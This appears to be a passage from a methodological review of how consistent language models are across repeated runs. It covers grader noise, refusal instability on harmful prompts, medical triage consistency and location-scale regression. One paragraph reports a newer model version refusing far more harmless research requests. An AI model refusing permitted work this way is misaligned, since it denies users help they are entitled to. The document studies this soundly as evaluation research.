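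A grader's flipped verdict may also carry information. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) argues that a grader that changes its vote at temperature 0 may simply have rated the two answers as almost equally safe. That is a fair point, but the auditor still shouldn't count the change as a flip by the model under test.

To isolate grader noise, the auditor saves each answer and has it graded several times. Any difference between the labels for the same saved answer must come from the grading.

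### Generalizability theory

A candidate's exam mark depends on the candidate, the questions, the examiner and the day. In 1972 Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory, a framework for estimating how much each of these contributes to the variation in marks.

The evaluator first decides what the scores should tell apart, such as safe and unsafe answers. Other conditions that could acceptably have been different, such as the grader or the wording of the grading instructions, are called facets. For answers (a), graders (g) and wordings (w), the variance of a single score is:

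σ²(a) + σ²(g) + σ²(w) + σ²(ag) + σ²(aw) + σ²(gw) + σ²(rest)

The grader component, σ²(g), is large if some graders are stricter than others on every answer. The interaction σ²(ag) is large if graders disagree about which answers are unsafe. The last term contains the differences between repeats and any more complicated interactions. To estimate the components, the evaluator has every grader score every answer under every wording, preferably several times, and fits a regression with a random term for each component. The estimates also help the evaluator plan the next test, because averaging over four graders, for example, divides the grader component by four.

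Messing applied the method to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Three language models repeatedly graded 141 answers to 36 prompts as safe or unsafe, using different wordings of the instructions. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Differences between answers within a hazard category accounted for 20.8%, disagreement between graders about particular answers for 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each grader for 12.4%. Wording on its own and repeated grading each accounted for less than 0.5%.

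Repeats matter even though the last figure is small. These figures are shares of the uncertainty in the *average*, and noise between repeats mostly cancels out over 141 answers. Messing notes that this noise is a large component of the uncertainty in individual answers, which an audit for erratic behaviour has to examine. The tested models also wrote each answer only once, so all the variation between repeats here comes from the graders.

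The grader was much less consistent in some categories than in others. The variance between its gradings of the same answer was 0.001 for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, and 0.033 for answers about sex crimes. Doubling the variance gives the chance that two gradings of the same answer disagree, which is about 0.2% for specialised advice and 6.6% for sex crimes. These values are imprecise because the 141 answers were spread over 12 categories. Even so, an auditor who ignored the grader's inconsistency could easily conclude that the model itself is erratic on sex crimes.

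Estimates of variance components are often imprecise because studies include only a few models or graders. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks, with four kinds of surrounding software. The interaction between model and benchmark was the largest component, at 58.8%, meaning that the models' relative safety depended on the test. The estimated share of variance from stable differences between models was 0.25, but the 95% interval, from 0 to 0.88, is too wide to rule out much.

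A variance component also shows only that scores differ when something changes, and the measuring instrument can cause the difference. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about brands in eight languages. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in how positive the answers seemed. When English was excluded, it accounted for 5.1% of a much smaller total variance. English answers may really have been more negative, but English was also the only one of the eight languages in which the classifier that scored the answers had documented training for this task.

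### When repeats agree and conclusions still change

Agreement between repeats can be high even if other sources of variation are large. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how with simulated data. Three language models grade 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each. The relevant variance components are:

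- 1.089 for real differences between texts
- 0.278 for interactions, where the ranking of the texts depends on the grader, the wording or both
- 0.108 for repeats and other leftover variation

An evaluator who runs one grader repeatedly with one wording will see the same interaction effects every time, so can't distinguish them from real differences between the texts. The apparent reliability is (1.089 + 0.278) / 1.475, or 0.93, which most researchers would consider excellent. If the ranking is supposed to hold for other graders and wordings, the interactions count as error and the reliability is 1.089 / 1.475, or 0.74.

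More repeats barely help, since five runs raise the figure only to 0.78 and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.80. Three graders used once each give 0.87 with fewer runs. Kishore chose the variances, so the exact numbers don't apply to real models, but the same reasoning applies wherever interactions are larger than the noise between repeats.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a real case in which a grader reviewed an agent that had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The grader wrongly labelled the agent's behaviour unsafe, and repeated the error in three reruns. It switched to "safe" only when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the grading policy.

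Messing found something similar on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The published error bars reflect only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for differences between tasks and between the software that surrounds the model, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

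### What a fixed seed leaves in place

Fixing the sampling seed removes at most one component, the random choice of words. The others need their own repeats:

| Source | What the auditor repeats | Does fixing the seed remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random word choice | The same prompt with new seeds | Yes, if the provider honours the seed |
| Serving system | The same prompt and seed at different times or batch sizes | No |
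| Wording | The same request in other words, with several runs of each | No |
| Grader | The grading of a saved answer | No |

Retraining the model with a new training seed is a further source, which no amount of prompting can reveal.

For most audits it is better to leave the random seed unset, use the temperature that real users get, and run several wordings several times each. Regrading a sample of the saved answers then shows how many of the flips come from the grader. This approach mixes the provider's serving noise with the sampling noise, but users experience the two together, and they only need separating if someone wants to fix one of them.

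## How often refusals and medical answers change between runs

When a tester repeats each harmful prompt 20 times, small open models change their decision about whether to refuse at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. Most of this variation comes from a minority of prompts. Larger models seem to vary less, but there is less evidence about them. In medicine, GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent triage advice on a fifth of cases, but most of its errors were the same on every run.

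### Twenty runs on each of 876 harmful prompts

Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Graders labelled each of the 70,080 answers as refuse, partial or comply.

Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's 20 runs that received its most common label. On one request for a copyrighted passage, for example, the model refused 10 times, partly answered 7 times and complied 3 times, so the index is 10/20, or 0.5. A prompt counts as unstable if its index is below 0.8. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose 20 labels are not all the same. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the grader, the results were:

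| Model | Flip rate | Unstable prompts | Mean index | Answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

Larsen suggests that stability may trade off against caution, because Gemma is both the steadiest model and the least likely to refuse. Four models are too few to establish this, and Llama refuses almost exactly as often as Gemma but flips on about 50% more prompts.

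The flip rate includes prompts on which a model only moved between refusing and giving a partial answer, although the abstract describes flips as refusing on some runs and complying on others. The rate also rises with the number of runs per prompt, so rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable. For example, a model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time has a 23% chance of flipping at least once in five runs and a 64% chance in twenty.

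### What happens at a single temperature

The 20 runs mix four temperatures, while a real service normally uses one. Larsen also gives flip rates for single temperatures: 9.5% at temperature 0 and 19.6% at 1.0. The mean index falls from 0.951 to 0.896. (The 5.1% and 23.6% quoted earlier were for one model. Larsen doesn't specify which models the new figures cover.)

These numbers are hard to reconcile if a flip means any difference between the five runs. Five runs that don't all match have an index of at most 0.8. If only 9.5% of prompts flipped at temperature 0, most of those would have to split two, two and one between the three labels to bring the mean down to 0.951. More likely, the 9.5% counts prompts with an index below 0.8, and a larger share flipped at least once.

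Even 9.5% is surprisingly high for temperature 0. Larsen suggests that rounding on the graphics chips may be responsible. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), which also used temperature 0, refusal verdicts changed on only 1.0% to 4.3% of items across four to eight runs, and the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. Kadadekar's batching experiments found even lower rates for most models. Larsen's rate may be higher partly because of the third label, which makes a small change in an answer more likely to change its label.

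Higher temperatures made decisions less stable without making the model comply more. The share of answers that fully complied was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0. Larsen attributes this to the text becoming less coherent and so less likely to help with the request. A tester who looked only at average compliance would have judged temperature 1.0 the safest setting.

### How much depends on the grader

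Larsen first used Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, a larger version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the tested models. With this grader, Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 32%, and 14.3% of its prompts were unstable. When Claude 3.5 Haiku graded the same answers, the flip rate was 27.3% and 10.4% of prompts were unstable. The gap between graders was larger for Qwen 2.5's refusal rate, which was 90.8% with Llama and 81.3% with Claude.

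The abstract reports 91.7% agreement between the two graders, but the body reports 89.0%, which matches the paper's table of paired labels. Many of the disagreements are about whether a cautious answer is a refusal or a partial answer, but on 940 of 35,040 answers, the Llama grader recorded a refusal where Claude recorded full compliance. Larsen doesn't report having the same grader label an answer twice, so it isn't clear how many flips come from the grading.

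### How many runs are enough

A single run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.0% with three runs and 97.8% with ten. The stability index is the chance that a randomly chosen run has the majority label, so the 92.4% is the average index for whichever answers Larsen used and not really a separate finding.

Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt. That may be enough to guess the majority label, but it is too few to find unstable prompts. A model that refuses a prompt 85% of the time will refuse it in all three runs 61% of the time, and the tester will not see that its answers vary.

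### Which harmful prompts were unstable

The variation in Larsen's models is concentrated in a minority of prompts. Llama 3.1 8B had a mean index of 0.944, so 5.6% of its runs departed from the majority label. If every prompt had the same 5.6% chance of a departure on each run, about 68% of prompts would have flipped and fewer than 1% would have been unstable. In fact, 27% flipped and 10% were unstable. This pattern is much closer to the earlier model C, which had twenty unsettled prompts, than to model B, which was evenly erratic.

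Much of the variation also seems to come from copyright requests. About 100 of the 112 copyright requests (89%) were unstable. With the Llama grader, about 125 of all 876 prompts were unstable for Llama 3.1 8B. If both figures come from the same runs, copyright requests make up about four-fifths of the unstable prompts, and only about 3% of the other prompts were unstable.

Larsen also tested whether a prompt's style predicts instability. Prompts with several sentences were somewhat less stable (a correlation of −0.21 with the index), and prompts containing words such as "bomb" or "kill" were somewhat more stable (0.18). Each feature accounts for less than 5% of the variation in the index. A regression that combined such features had an AUC of 0.70, meaning that it gave an unstable prompt a higher risk score than a stable one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A prompt's topic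 therefore looks like a better guide to instability than its style.

The result for dangerous words is mildly reassuring, because the models were least consistent on song lyrics and book passages, where a wrong decision usually does less harm than giving out instructions for a weapon.

### A hundred runs per prompt

Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing is based on the engineering practice of running electronic parts under stress until they fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied it to four models with 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. A quick test used three runs per prompt at temperature 0. The full test used 100 runs at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

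Google's Gemma 3n E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B looked almost equally safe on the quick test, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, respectively. Over 100 runs per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs can hide important differences in reliability.

The extra runs can't explain this result, because three runs and 100 runs of the same prompts estimate the same average. In the full test, 5.4% of Gemma's answers were harmful, which would score 0 on the quick test, and 14.1% failed to refuse clearly, which would score one half. Gemma should therefore have scored about 0.88 on the quick test, but it scored 0.978. That gap is far too large to be chance, so something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the scoring.

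The comparison between the models also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Counted as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and unclear refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| The above and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater told the grader to fail any answer to a harmful request that lacked an explicit refusal, even if it gave only safe or academic information. Some of Gemma's "failures" may therefore be harmless.

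The failure rates also don't show whether Gemma is more like model A, which always fails on the same prompts, or model B. A hundred runs per prompt are more than enough to tell, but Broadwater mainly reports averages by model and risk category. Failures appeared in many more categories in the full test, partly because each category had more chances to show one.

### Fine-tuned models

Companies often fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. Earlier researchers had removed anything related to safety from both datasets. Fraser and colleagues trained five versions of each combination of model and dataset, changing only the training seed, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests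 that each version fulfilled.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. It also made them harder to measure, because five repeats of the test on the same model generally gave a wider range of scores than before. Given the same request to insult Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user on one run and produced racist abuse on another.

In the most extreme case, two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. These tests were at temperature 0.7, so some of the gap comes from sampling. But with 440 prompts, sampling alone would give each score a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points, so the training seed probably mattered too, although this was the largest gap among many comparisons.

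The scores cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show which requests became unstable. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. When Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, it was much less harmful than the versions trained on answers written by people. GPT-4o mini became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, which they attribute to extra safeguards in that service. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) adds that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark and grader.

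### Larger models

Larsen's largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the models most people use. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026, including several of the best then available. One part used 15 requests for dangerous biological help that any safe model should refuse. Each model responded to each request five times at temperature 0.7.

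Seven models refused on all 75 runs: four versions of Claude, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused on 72, and the other 11 models refused on between 1 and 67. Weidener and colleagues report totals for each model, from which some changes between runs can be inferred. Each request was run five times, so a model that always made the same decision on a given request would have a total that is a multiple of five. Eleven of the 12 models that sometimes failed to refuse have totals that aren't, so each of them changed its decision on at least one request.

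The main part of the test had 141 prompts about protein design, ranging from harmless research to work on dangerous toxins. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made different decisions on 6 of 703 paired runs, or 0.9%. The earlier formula for comparing two wordings also works for two models, and it implies that the two models disagree with each other at least as often as repeated runs of one model disagree on average. Two runs of the same Claude model on the same prompt therefore disagreed roughly 1% of the time or less.

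For Larsen's models, runs departed from the majority label 3.5% of the time for Gemma and 6.2% for the two Qwen models. Two runs on the same prompt must get different labels at least that often. The comparison is loose because the prompts were different and Larsen used three labels, but it suggests that these Claude models were steadier.

Claude's consistency in refusing may be due to Anthropic's filters rather than the models. On the 15 dangerous requests, every Claude refusal came from a content filter, so Weidener and colleagues treat their results as describing Anthropic's whole service. This makes no difference to a user of that service, but someone who runs the model without the filter can't count on the same consistency.

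Consistent refusals can also be wrong. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 paired runs changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed the other way. Refusals of harmless research requests rose from 33% to 77%, while both versions refused all of the most dangerous requests.

### The same patient ten times

Medical questions usually have clearer correct answers than refusal decisions do, so repeated runs can show whether a model is consistently right or consistently wrong. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 written notes from 50 invented phone calls to a nurse and asked it to choose one of five levels of urgency for each. They ran each case ten times with the model alone, with web search, with the text of a relevant guideline, and with their own system, in which the model answers the guideline's questions and a fixed rule turns the answers into advice.

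| Method | Average accuracy | Cases that flipped | Right on all ten runs | Wrong on all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.8% | 10 | 28 | 12 |
| With web search | 70.6% | 13 | 28 | 9 |
| With guideline text | 91.8% | 6 | 43 | 1 |
| Answering guideline questions | 96.6% | 3 | 47 | 0 |

In each row, the last three columns add up to 50. The cases that were wrong on all ten runs can't have flipped, so the model must have given the same wrong answer every time. For the model alone, these 12 cases account for 70% of errors. It usually erred by recommending care that was too urgent. A clinic that ran each case several times and looked for disagreement would miss most of the model's errors.

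In the last row, by contrast, all the remaining errors are on three cases that the system also got right at least once. Variance makes up a larger share of the error even though the system flips on far fewer cases, as in the earlier example of error-incoherence.

Janiszewski and colleagues tested their own system on cases written by the publisher of the guidelines. The system was only 41% and 58% accurate on two outside sets of cases, although clinical experts thought those cases lacked necessary details. Real callers also leave out details, so the improvement in consistency may be smaller in practice.

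### Medical exam questions

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked small models 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, ten times each. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. Four models with extra medical training were consistent on 49% to 96% of the questions at temperature 0.3, the lowest setting tested.

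The average score barely reflected this. When the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of questions Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B answered consistently fell from 88% to 61%, but its accuracy fell only from 71.7% to 69.1%. Even at the higher temperature, its score had a standard deviation of just 0.7 percentage points across the ten repeats, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Consistent answers weren't necessarily correct. BioMistral-7B answered 75% of the questions consistently but got only about a third of those right.

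Larger models were more consistent on a separate test of general knowledge. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96% to 99% of the questions at their best temperatures, compared with 53% to 79% for three small models. Pinhanez and colleagues warn that larger models are more likely to have seen the questions in training, which could make them look more consistent than they would be on new questions.

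### The worst of several answers

A patient who gets a bad answer isn't helped by the good answers other people received. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models answer health questions, measures the risk of bad answers with worst-at-k, the expected worst score among k answers to the same question.

Suppose a model's four answers to a question score 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for an average of 0.6. The lower scores in the six possible pairs are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, so worst-at-2, the average of these, is about 0.47. If answers are either right or wrong and the model is right with probability p, worst-at-k is pᵏ, because all k answers have to be right.

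The triage answers are scored right or wrong, so worst-at-10 is the share of cases that the model got right on all ten runs. For GPT-5.2 alone, it is 56%, compared with an average accuracy of 65.8%. Web search raises the average to 70.6% but leaves worst-at-10 at 56%, so the improvement wouldn't help someone who needs the model to be right every time. For the system that answers guideline questions, worst-at-10 is 94%.

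A low worst-at-k can mean that a model is erratic or always bad. The drop from the average to worst-at-k is a better sign of erratic behaviour, since a case the model always gets wrong lowers both numbers equally. The drop is 10 percentage points for the model alone, 15 with web search and 3 for the guideline system.

Worst-at-k is also very sensitive to grading errors because it selects the lowest scores. If a grader wrongly fails a random 5% of good answers, a model that is always right will score only about 60% on worst-at-10. Graders do judge inconsistently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that one grader changed its verdict on 2.9% of items over five passes, and another agreed with itself on only 71 of 82.

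### Which medical questions get unsteady answers

The variation in the triage test was also concentrated in certain cases, though less clearly than in Larsen's data. If the variation had been spread evenly across all 50 cases, GPT-5.2 on its own would have changed its answer between runs on about 21 of them. It did so on 10, which is too few to work out what those cases have in common.

One plausible cause of this inconsistency is a lack of clear criteria, as with the warnings about controlled drugs that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 became more consistent when it had a guideline, but not when it could search the web, perhaps because its searches returned different pages on different runs. Responses to copyright requests might vary for a similar reason, since it is often unclear how much of a song or book a model may quote.

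Models' ratings may also vary more under time pressure. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found this effect when the scenario allowed only a short visit, but the study covered just two patients. Physicians' ratings varied more than the models', with median standard deviations of 0.77 to 1.39 compared with 0.40 to 0.55. The physicians' figures include differences between doctors, so they don't show that a model is steadier than an individual doctor.

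The amount of variation depends on what the tester measures, as with the creative tasks. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) put the same clinical questions to several models in three identical rounds and checked whether they supported their claims with quotations. GPT-5.4 mini's score for word-for-word quotation stayed between 95.6% and 96.5%, while a stricter score ranged from 60.3% to 68.8%.

It is harder to tell whether some groups of patients get less consistent advice than others. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that models changed their triage recommendations more than physicians did when only the patient's gender or the tone of the description changed. That result concerns rewording, and some of the changes could be ordinary variation between runs. To find out whether advice is less consistent for women than for men, a tester would have to run both versions of each case many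 times and compare how often the advice changes between runs of each version.

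## Modelling the spread as well as the average

An auditor comparing how consistent a language model is on two kinds of prompt needs a regression that predicts the spread of the outcomes as well as their average. Suppose a model scores the urgency of patients' questions about medicines from 0 to 100. The auditor runs every prompt several times to see whether the scores vary more for questions about children's doses than for other questions.

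### Ordinary regression

Ordinary regression predicts the average score from features of the prompt:

score = β₀ + β₁ × child + error

Here "child" is 1 for dosing questions about children and 0 for other questions. β₀ is the average score for other questions, and β₁ is how much higher or lower the average is for questions about children. The regression estimates a single standard deviation for the errors, so it assumes that scores are equally spread out for every prompt. Bürkner (2025) remarks in *Estimating Distributional Models with brms* that this assumption is so common that researchers often don't know they can relax it.

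A mixed model adds a random effect for each prompt, so prompts with the same features can have different averages, but it usually still assumes a constant spread. Kishore and Żatuchin both fitted mixed models.

A constant spread sometimes describes the data well. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), four language models rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The residuals, or differences between actual and predicted ratings, had a similar spread for high and low predictions and for all four models. Comparing residuals this way is easy and worth doing, but it could miss a difference in spread between two kinds of statement with the same predicted rating.

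### The location-scale model

Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas introduced the mixed-effects location-scale model in 2008 to study people who reported their mood many times. Their "person" becomes a prompt here, and their "occasion" becomes a run. For run j of prompt i, the model has two equations:

score_ij = β₀ + β₁ × child_i + υ_i + ε_ij

log(variance of ε_ij) = τ₀ + τ₁ × child_i + ω_i

The first equation models the location, or average, of the scores. The random effect υ_i is the gap between prompt i's average and the average for prompts of its kind, and the variance of these gaps is the between-prompt variance. The last term, ε_ij, is the gap between prompt i's score on run j and its average.

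The second equation models scale, which here is the within-prompt variance. This variance is exp(τ₀) for a typical ordinary question and exp(τ₁) times as much for a typical question about a child. The random effect ω_i lets a prompt be steadier or more erratic than others with the same features. The logarithm keeps the predicted variance positive. The model assumes that υ_i and ω_i both follow bell curves centred on 0, and most versions allow them to be correlated. A third equation can let the between-prompt variance depend on features too, but an auditor interested only in differences between runs can leave it out.

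Suppose the variance is 4 for a typical ordinary question and τ₁ is 2.2. The variance for a typical question about a child is then 4 × exp(2.2), or about 36, so the standard deviations are 2 and 6. The averages may still be equal. If both kinds of question average 60 and a clinic phones back everyone who scores above 70, a typical question about a child will cross the line on about one run in 21, and a typical ordinary question almost never will. Ordinary regression would find no difference between them. (Some software, including Bürkner's, predicts the logarithm of the standard deviation instead of the variance. The same effect then has a coefficient of 1.1.)

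The standard deviation of ω_i, written σ_ω, measures how much the variation differs among prompts with the same features. If it is 0.5, about two-thirds of the questions about children have standard deviations between 4.7 and 7.7. An auditor can also fit the model with and without features in the scale equation and compare σ_ω. If σ_ω is large without features, some prompts are much more erratic than others, and a big drop when the features are added means that they account for much of that difference. In *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025) found such a drop in repeated blood tests from 312 liver patients, though σ_ω remained above zero.

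If scores vary more on some prompts than on others, one intraclass correlation can't describe them all. *Putting the individual into reliability* (Williams, Martin and Rast, 2021) calculated one for each person in an experiment where 121 people identified the number of characters on a screen about 90 times each. The standard deviation of a person's reaction times ranged from 94 to 321 milliseconds. The usual intraclass correlation was 0.21, but the individual ones ranged from 0.08 to 0.51. In the urgency example, if the between-prompt variance is 100, the intraclass correlation is 100/104 = 0.96 for a typical ordinary question and 100/136 = 0.74 for a typical question about a child, so a single run estimates the average score less reliably for a question about a child.

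### Why not calculate a standard deviation for each prompt

It would be simpler to calculate the standard deviation of each prompt's scores and compare the results. The problem is that a standard deviation from a few runs is very imprecise. If the scores follow a bell curve, its relative error after n runs is about 1/√(2(n − 1)):

| Runs per prompt | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
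| Relative error of the standard deviation | 41% | 35% | 24% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

Suppose 100 prompts all have a true standard deviation of 2 and an auditor runs each one five times. About 95 of the calculated standard deviations will lie between 0.7 and 3.3. As with the evenly erratic model B, the highest few could look like a weak spot by chance.

Researchers do report figures like these for language models. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the variance of political test scores over four runs. With so few runs, one standard deviation must be about four times another for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives a standard deviation over ten sampling seeds for each question and each of 12 models. It shows no variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only because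 Anthropic's interface has no seed setting.

At the other extreme, an auditor can average the variance over all the prompts. *Latent Coherence* (2026) averages the variance between three wordings of each item. The average is much more precise than the figure for any one item, but it can't show which items vary most.

### Partial pooling

A location-scale model takes a middle course called partial pooling. It estimates a prompt's log variance by combining the prompt's own runs with the value that the scale equation predicts from its features. The weight on the prompt's own runs is roughly:

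σ_ω² / (σ_ω² + 2/(n − 1))

The term 2/(n − 1) approximates the sampling variance of a log variance calculated from n runs. The prompt's own runs therefore count for more when n is large or when prompts with the same features really differ a lot.

Suppose σ_ω is 0.5 and a typical ordinary question has a standard deviation of 2, but the auditor calculates 4 for one particular question. With five runs, the weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third, and the estimate shrinks from 4 to about 2.5. With 20 runs, the weight is 0.70 and the estimate is about 3.3. (The exact calculation shrinks them slightly less.)

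Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it understates the variation of the rare prompt that really is as erratic as it looks. An auditor looking for such prompts should run the highest-ranked prompts many more times and judge them only on the new runs.

Adding prompts is usually better than adding repeats for comparing regions. If σ_ω is 0.5 and the auditor has 1,000 runs for a region, 200 prompts with five runs each will estimate the region's typical standard deviation with an error of about 3%. With 50 prompts and 20 runs each, the error will be about 4%, but the estimates for individual prompts will be much better.

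### Raw formulas compared with model estimates

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intraindividual means and variances from ecological momentary assessment data*, tested whether the extra complexity of a location-scale model is worthwhile. They simulated groups of 300 people, each with a true mean and a true spread, and made a health outcome depend on both. They then estimated each person's mean and spread from repeated observations, once with the raw formulas and once with a location-scale model, and used the estimates to predict the outcome. The true coefficient for spread was 0.5 in all the cases below. Coverage is how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

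| Simulated data | Raw formula: estimate (coverage) | Location-scale model: estimate (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 observations for three-quarters of people, 30 for the rest | 0.440 (82%) | 0.479 (91%) |
| 30% of observations missing, depending on the person's spread | 0.434 (79%) | 0.491 (92%) |
| Answers on a five-point scale | 0.266 (23%) | 0.436 (81%) |
| Answers on an eight-point scale | 0.506 (73%) | 0.492 (95%) |

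The location-scale model did better overall, and its advantage was largest on the five-point scale. But only 26% of attempts to fit it to five-point data succeeded, and the results exclude the failures. The simulated spreads also followed the exponential form that the model assumes, which probably helped it. On the eight-point scale, the raw formula's average estimate was slightly closer to the true value, though its confidence intervals were still too narrow.

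The two methods mostly agreed on real mood ratings from 283 young adults. Among those with more than 30 ratings, the correlation between the two estimates of spread was 0.96 for positive mood and 0.93 for negative mood. The methods differed more for the 23 people with ten or fewer ratings. Their average spread in positive mood was 0.51 standard deviations above the norm for the sample when calculated with the raw formula, and 0.36 when estimated with the model.

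Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice hardly matters if each participant has more than 50 observations and all have nearly the same number. An auditor can run every prompt the same number of times, so the location-scale model's advantage in handling unequal numbers of observations will often be smaller than it is for researchers whose participants skip surveys. Audits with only five runs per prompt should benefit more from shrinkage, but the simulations didn't test such small numbers.

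### Fitting the model

A location-scale model is harder to fit than an ordinary regression because the software has to allow for two unobserved effects, υ_i and ω_i, for every prompt. Maximum likelihood finds the coefficients that make the observed scores most probable, averaged over all the values these effects could take. That average has no exact formula, so the software approximates it on a grid. With ten values of each effect, it has to evaluate 100 combinations per prompt.

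Bayesian software usually relies on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which takes a long series of random steps through the possible values and spends most of its time on those that fit the data well. *Fast Estimation and Valid Statistical Inference for Mixed‐Effect Location‐Scale Models* (Wu and Hedeker, 2026) proposes a faster method, variational inference, which replaces the complicated distribution of the unknown values with a simpler one and adjusts it to match the original as closely as possible. With 200 people and 60 observations each, this method took 1 second, maximum likelihood took 88 seconds, and Markov chain Monte Carlo took 58 minutes. With 20 observations each, the slowest method took 6 minutes, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle for most audits.

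The fast method's intervals can be too narrow. Without a correction, its 95% intervals for coefficients in the within-person variance equation contained the true value 87% to 94% of the time. The correction raised this to about 95% but made the intervals for between-person variance worse. Refitting the model to many random resamples of the people fixed both and took about five minutes. The method also assumes that υ_i and ω_i are unrelated. When they were related in the simulated data, the average estimate of σ_ω was 0.76 instead of 0.70, which would make the variation look more uneven than it is.

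Dzubur, Ponnada and colleagues (2020), in *MixWILD*, describe a free program of that name that fits these models without any coding. In Bürkner's brms, a package for the R programming language, the urgency example takes two lines:

```
score ~ child + (1 |q| prompt)
sigma ~ child + (1 |q| prompt)
```

The terms in brackets give each prompt its own random effect in both equations, and the shared letter q lets the two effects be correlated.

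### Ceilings, floors and skew

A score can't go above 100, so the scores for a prompt that averages near 100 can't vary much. Suppose a language model's scores for a prompt would average 100 with a standard deviation of 6 if the scale had no upper limit. If the model gives 100 whenever it would have given a higher score, the standard deviation falls to 3.5.

A plot of each prompt's standard deviation against its mean will usually reveal this problem. Dzubur and colleagues deal with it by adding υ_i and υ_i² to the scale equation. The squared term allows for steadier scores at both ends of the scale than in the middle. These terms adjust only for how far a prompt is from the average for its kind, so the auditor should also check whether one kind of question has scores closer to the middle of the scale than the other.

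Another option is beta regression, which is designed for scores with fixed limits. *A Percentile-Focused Regression Method for Applied Data with Irregular Error Structures* (2026) explains that a score with mean μ on a scale from 0 to 1 then has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where a second equation predicts the precision, φ. If φ is 24, the standard deviation is 10 points for a prompt that averages 50 out of 100, but only 4.4 points for one that averages 95. Beta regression would treat these two prompts as equally precise, which is useful for finding the cause of a difference in spread. But patients who ask the second question do get steadier scores, so an auditor should report the standard deviations as well. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 need separate treatment.

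Outcomes such as answer length have no upper limit and are often skewed, with a few very high values. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) analysed answers with a median length of about 240 words and a maximum of about 1,370. Taking logarithms of the lengths made the distribution more symmetric and did not change the conclusions about averages.

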